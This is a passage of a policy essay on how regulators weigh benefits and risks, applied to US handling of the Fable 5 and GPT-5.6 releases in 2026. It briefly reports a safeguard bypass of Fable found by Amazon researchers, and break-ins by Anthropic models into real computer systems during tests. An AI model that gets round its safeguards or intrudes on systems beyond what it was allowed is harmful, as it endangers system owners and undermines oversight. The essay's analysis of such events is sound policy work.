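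Coates favored listing costs and benefits and reasoning about them openly. He objected to presenting guesses as measurements, because an exact-looking number can hide the judgement that produced it. Agencies that expect to be sued over their economic analysis have a reason to produce numbers even where they have no good way of calculating them. In 2011, after two business lobby groups sued, a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors, because it found the Commission's economic analysis inadequate.

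Supporters of quantification reply that the methods improve only if somebody has to use them. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl pointed out that environmental agencies also started with poor data, and that decades of required analysis produced better studies and a widely used value for a human life. Cass Sunstein argued that an agency unable to estimate a benefit can still calculate how large it would need to be to justify a rule. The pressure had some effect on the SEC, which hired more economists and wrote new guidance on economic analysis after losing in court in 2011.

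It is less clear whether economic analysis leads to better decisions. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the evidence across American agencies in 2008 and found that it had had little influence on regulation. Officials often write the analysis after they have chosen the rule. Still, a written estimate lets outsiders see when an agency was wrong. People could criticise the SEC's figure of 91,000 dollars because the SEC had published it. That is a good reason to make an AI authority write down its estimates, but a weaker reason to let a court strike down a decision because the estimates were rough.

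### Research that could start a pandemic

The closest precedent for weighing a small chance of a worldwide disaster comes from virology. In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Such gain-of-function experiments might help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, but an altered virus might also escape.

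Experts' estimates of that danger differed by a factor of more than three million. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that each laboratory doing this kind of work had between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, replied that a laboratory like his own would start one less than once in 33 billion years. Most of the gap comes from disagreement over how much particular safety measures reduce the risk and whether past accidents at other laboratories are relevant.

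In October 2014 the US government stopped paying for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and ordered a formal assessment of their risks and benefits. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of this research, hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to carry it out. Gryphon's 2016 report was about a thousand pages long.

Gryphon found that researchers knew too little about how often laboratory workers make mistakes to predict how often a virus would escape, so the argument about probabilities remained unsettled. It therefore estimated how much more dangerous an altered virus would be than a natural one, and described the benefits in words. An official reading the report could learn which experiments were riskier than others, but could not subtract the risks from the benefits.

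The assessment was still useful because it showed that most gain-of-function work added little danger and that a small group of experiments accounted for most of the concern. In 2017 the government replaced the funding pause with a special review for that group. A project could pass only if its benefits justified its risks and no safer method would answer the same question equally well. The second condition resembles the rule that a merger's savings must depend on the merger. It would suit AI releases too, because reviewers can often judge whether a safer route exists without knowing how large the benefit is.

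The new system's initial screening was weak. The agency funding a project decided whether to send it for special review, and only a few projects were reviewed over the next five years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised the policy for not explaining how likely a dangerous result had to be before a project needed review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the government had a stricter policy. After Covid-19 and the dispute over whether it came from a laboratory, few politicians wanted to defend the earlier balance between benefits and risks.

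### The decision not to restrict open models

In 2024 the US government weighed the benefits and risks of releasing one class of AI models, those whose weights anyone can download. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked the Commerce Department to report on them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a small agency that mainly advises on communications policy, did the work. It received more than 300 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024.

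NTIA's report weighed the added risks of open weights, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, against benefits for research, competition and privacy. NTIA measured risk against what people could already do with closed models and an internet search. It concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions at that time nor ruled them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and be ready to act.

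This was a reasonable conclusion for the models of 2024. Tests had found little added danger, and the benefits to researchers were already visible. But NTIA had no power to demand companies' private test results. It relied heavily on published research and on comments from people with a stake in the answer, so it could say more about the direction of each effect than about its size.

Waiting for evidence is riskier when a release can't be reversed. NTIA's advice let developers keep publishing weights while the government gathered evidence, so any warning from a published model would come after people had downloaded it. The advice therefore depended on spotting danger before a dangerous model's weights were published, for instance by testing closed models that had reached the same ability earlier. President Trump revoked the executive order behind NTIA's report in January 2025, before the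 government had built the full monitoring system the report described.

NTIA's report also shows how much the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. It found the evidence insufficient in both directions, and the models stayed available because nobody needed permission to publish them. If publishing them had required approval, the same finding would have kept them off the market.

### Staff, deadlines and blame

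Regulators need many staff to weigh benefits against risks. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks send them hundreds of figures every quarter. The FDA has thousands of scientists, and fees from drug companies pay for about two thirds of its work on human drugs. The fee for an application to sell a new drug is more than 4 million dollars, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so an AI developer could easily afford a similar fee.

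When Congress introduced the fees in 1992, the FDA agreed in return to review deadlines, now about ten months for most new drugs once it has accepted the application. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, a deadline can push reviewers to approve a product while they still have doubts. An AI regulator with a 30-day limit would face stronger pressure of the same kind, so the law should specify what happens when time runs out. If the model then goes on sale automatically, a developer gains from answering questions slowly.

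Access to information matters as much as numbers. US law requires companies to register most clinical trials publicly before they know the results, which makes it harder to hide the ones that fail. Requiring AI developers to register dangerous-capability tests beforehand would cost very little and would give the authority access to information close to what the FDA has.

Officials also respond to blame, and they are blamed more for harmful approvals than for delays. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find any case where Congress had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while it had held hearings on approvals too often to count. Economists have long suspected that this makes the agency too cautious.

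*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, compares the FDA's usual standard of proof with the one that would do patients the least harm overall. It finds the usual standard too strict for deadly diseases with no good treatment and too lenient for some milder ones. Overcautious officials would be too strict for every disease, so the pattern is better explained by the use of one fixed standard for very different diseases. A single standard for all AI releases would have the same fault.

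People who lose from delay can also organise. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency had already begun to loosen its rules, and in 1992 it created a faster approval route for drugs that treat serious illnesses. The activists knew which drugs they were waiting for and that they might die before getting them, so they were much easier to organise than the people an unreleased AI model would have helped.

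Developers, on the other hand, will press for approval, and politicians worry about falling behind China. In finance, where banks resist costly rules and a crisis may be decades away, officials have often been too lenient and were blamed for it only after 2008. An AI authority would probably be lenient until the first disaster and very strict afterward, as happened with virus research.

One remedy is to check whether refusals and delays were mistakes. The FDA rarely learns what a rejected drug would have done, because nobody sells it. An AI authority could often learn what a rejected model would have done, because another company is likely to release a similar one within a year, at home or abroad. If the authority recorded its forecast each time it refused or delayed a model, it could compare the forecast with what people then did with the similar one, and publish how many lives and how much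 money its caution had lost or saved.

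## How the US government handled model releases in 2026

In the spring of 2026 the White House came close to proposing drug-style approval for AI models. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, and on 6 May Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said on television that new models might reach the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". By the end of June the government had held back two leading models, though not under a rule requiring that kind of proof.

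### From "proven safe" to voluntary access

Hassett was describing an executive order that officials were still drafting. He expected its testing to cover all AI companies eventually, but according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), it was unclear whether testing would be compulsory. A voluntary programme already existed. The day before the interview, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would join OpenAI and Anthropic in letting its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release.

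Taken literally, "proven safe" is a stricter test than the FDA's because developers could not cite a model's benefits to justify its risks, and few developers could have met it.

President Trump called off the 21 May signing of an executive order on AI oversight because he feared the text would weaken America's lead over China. That draft reportedly asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut the maximum to 30 days.

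The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the government's access comes before the release to those partners.

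This is a capability threshold, but developers can't plan around it as they could with a published rule. It also covers only cyberattacks, so a model could be very useful for making biological weapons without reaching the threshold. The order contains no instructions for officials who think a model is too dangerous to release. The White House text includes a provision that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance.

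The administration talked about weighing benefits against risks only for its policy as a whole. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House promised "the right balance between innovation and national security". In a social media post quoted in O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), it said that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

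Lawyers doubted that the scheme would feel voluntary. Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order mentioned no consequences for a developer that stayed out, which left agencies free to set their own. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, thought such a developer might be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts. A commentary in Tech Policy Press objected that letting the NSA see a model first does not amount to a safety review. The NSA might learn a great deal about what a model can do without having any duty to tell anyone whether it is safe.

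### Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after the order. The same day, it released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The US government was among those who tested these safeguards before the launch.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, the Miami Herald reports. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

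Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government did not release the letter, and the public first saw it when Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of computer chips to China. For Fable, the department cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China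 and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about that risk, but finds no precedent for using the second power against all foreigners worldwide.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable was a hosted service, so a user in Canada never received the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated this kind of remote access to software as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests they didn't already cover it.

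Commerce could reply that access lets foreign companies copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same rules generally let foreigners in the United States receive finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court had much less reason to rule on them.

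The two sides describe the evidence differently. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI handled such assessments. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, did not have to sign off on the letter, and no interagency review took place.

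Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company then tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several could find the same software flaws that, according to the Amazon report, Fable had found. Every model it tested could reproduce the Amazon report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

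If those results are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it compared, so the government could repeat the tests. The best counterargument is that if researchers could get past the safeguards within days of the launch, somebody might later find a more serious bypass that exposed Mythos's full abilities. That was a reasonable worry, though officials don't appear to have published an estimate of how likely such a bypass was.

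On 26 June a second letter allowed certain US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. Fable had stronger safeguards but remained unavailable, because the exemption depended on who the users were. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. But the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If 10 in every million programming requests are malicious, and the filter stops them all but wrongly blocks one extra legitimate request in 1,000, it blocks about 100 extra legitimate requests for each malicious one. That may be a good trade if the malicious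 requests could lead to serious attacks, but a poor one if attackers can get the same help from an older model.

In addition to a better filter, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Lutnick reportedly wrote that the company would collaborate on future releases and tell the government about malicious activity. Although an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any system of approval, Lutnick announced that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

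### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the Fable order. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to give the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

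No statute or formal order required OpenAI to agree. But the request came less than two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI knew what might happen if it refused. When Kessler was later asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he told Congress that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the June order.

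The limited release began on 26 June. About 20 partners received access, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. OpenAI sent the government customers' names, and officials gave feedback on them, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explain in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

A person familiar with the talks told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests suggested less danger. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the strongest version had found flaws in two web browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own, so it stayed below the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might combine a model with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

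CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

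OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Without a published decision, outsiders can't tell which changes the government asked for or whether they made the model safer.

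### Weighing, threshold or negotiation

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices, with the Commerce Secretary involved |
| Power used | Export control law | None, only a request |
| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Main evidence | A report of a safeguard bypass and an unpublished government assessment | OpenAI's previews and CAISI's tests |
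| What the developer did | Added a filter and promised further cooperation | Made changes and answered questions |
| Sign that benefits counted | Early exemption for defenders of infrastructure | Early access for about 20 partners |
| Reasoned decision published | None found | None found |
| Length of restriction | 19 days | 13 days |

Fable's return looks more like the result of a negotiation than of applying a threshold or comparing benefits with risks, because the settlement included promises that had little to do with the bypass, such as computing power for government research. A capability threshold can't explain the return, because the underlying model was just as capable on 1 July as on 12 June. A threshold for safeguards would fit better, but the government had not published one. If officials had been comparing benefits with risks, they would have needed some estimate of what Fable's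 users were losing, and Anthropic's tests of other models should have been important evidence.

Capability mattered more at the beginning. It was the reported reason for restricting GPT-5.6, and the reason a bypass of Fable's safeguards was alarming. The government seems to have used a rough, unpublished threshold to decide which models needed its attention, then bargained over the conditions for release. In practice the burden of proof was on the two developers, but the government had not told either of them what it had to prove.

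Officials gave some weight to benefits when they let selected defenders of computer systems use the models early. This follows the logic of staged release and was probably the best part of how they handled both cases. But they don't appear to have estimated the benefits to everyone else, and OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from many defenders.

The restrictions may still have been worth their cost. If Fable's benefits were worth 4 billion dollars a year, as Heron's developer claimed for its model, 19 days without it would cost about 208 million dollars. To justify that cost, the delay had to reduce the chance of an attack causing 100 billion dollars in damage by about 0.2 percentage points. Anthropic's tests suggest that fixing this one bypass reduced it by less. The government's closer access to future models might make up the difference, but officials haven't published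 enough to check.

### Objections to case-by-case decisions

Both companies objected more to the process than to government involvement. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could hardly release new models. OpenAI called its limited release a "short-term step" and wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases".

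Anthropic has since proposed part of such a process. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The draft criteria are how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon report would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. The scale would help officials measure marginal risk, but it doesn't include the benefits of keeping a model available, and the companies drafting it would be affected by its ratings.

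Critics in Congress came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that, even if restricting Fable was justified, it was a serious problem that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

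Others worried about how officials might use so much discretion. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the June order as a step in the right direction but called the NSA director's role a "dangerous precedent", O'Brien reports. Londoño feared that the government could use that role against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In October he argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) that the government's power to punish AI companies still had few clear limits.

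The two cases don't show whether the government was biased. It gave Anthropic a compulsory order and OpenAI only a request, which is consistent with bias. But Fable was already on sale when officials learned of the bypass, while OpenAI had not yet launched its model, so a neutral government might have done the same. If the government had published a standard, outsiders could have checked whether it treated both companies alike.

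Officials also gained power by helping to choose which partners got access to GPT-5.6. The Economist had warned that long restrictions on the best models would give great power to the few people with access. A bank left off the partner list would have had no published criteria to consult and nobody to appeal to. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and later criticized its decisions, told Roytburg and Nolan that the country had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

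Improvising let officials deal with each model in under three weeks, while a formal rule can take years to write. They also could not have known in advance which bypass somebody would find. Mayer Brown adds that using emergency tools doesn't prevent the government from publishing more precise controls later. These are good reasons for improvising the first decision or two, but they get weaker with each new model, because officials have had more time to write down what they are looking for.

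All of these objections concern models that companies want to release. In a Brennan Center for Justice report, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses out of public view. The break-ins by Anthropic models into real computer systems during tests support this, since blocking a public release would not have prevented them. Under the June order, a company could use a covered model internally for months before offering it to the government.

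### The September accord

The administration's next step did address companies' internal practices. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies committed to technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord is voluntary but "morally binding", and leaves room for later federal legislation.

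Under the accord, companies are assessed on whether they manage danger well, but they still decide whether to release a particular model, so it is not an approval regime. For misalignment, this is closer to the company-wide assessments METR had recommended. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londoño called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

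A bill to make reviews mandatory failed to get through the Senate on the same day. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed such reviews exactly a year earlier in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under their bill, the Department of Energy would evaluate advanced models, and developers could not deploy one without taking part and handing over the information the department requested. The penalty for breaking this rule would be at least $1 million a day. But the bill set no safety standard for models to meet, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in its evaluation. The bill also did not require the department to weigh benefits.

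Some developers were asking for binding rules by then. OpenAI said on 9 September that it was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP. In December, Microsoft asked for a law that would let the government halt releases. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had meanwhile been negotiating legislation in private.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company must form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

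These dates are voluntary too, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Because of the order of the deadlines, an auditor hired in December may start work a month before the company has set the standards the auditor is supposed to check. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later be judging its own work.
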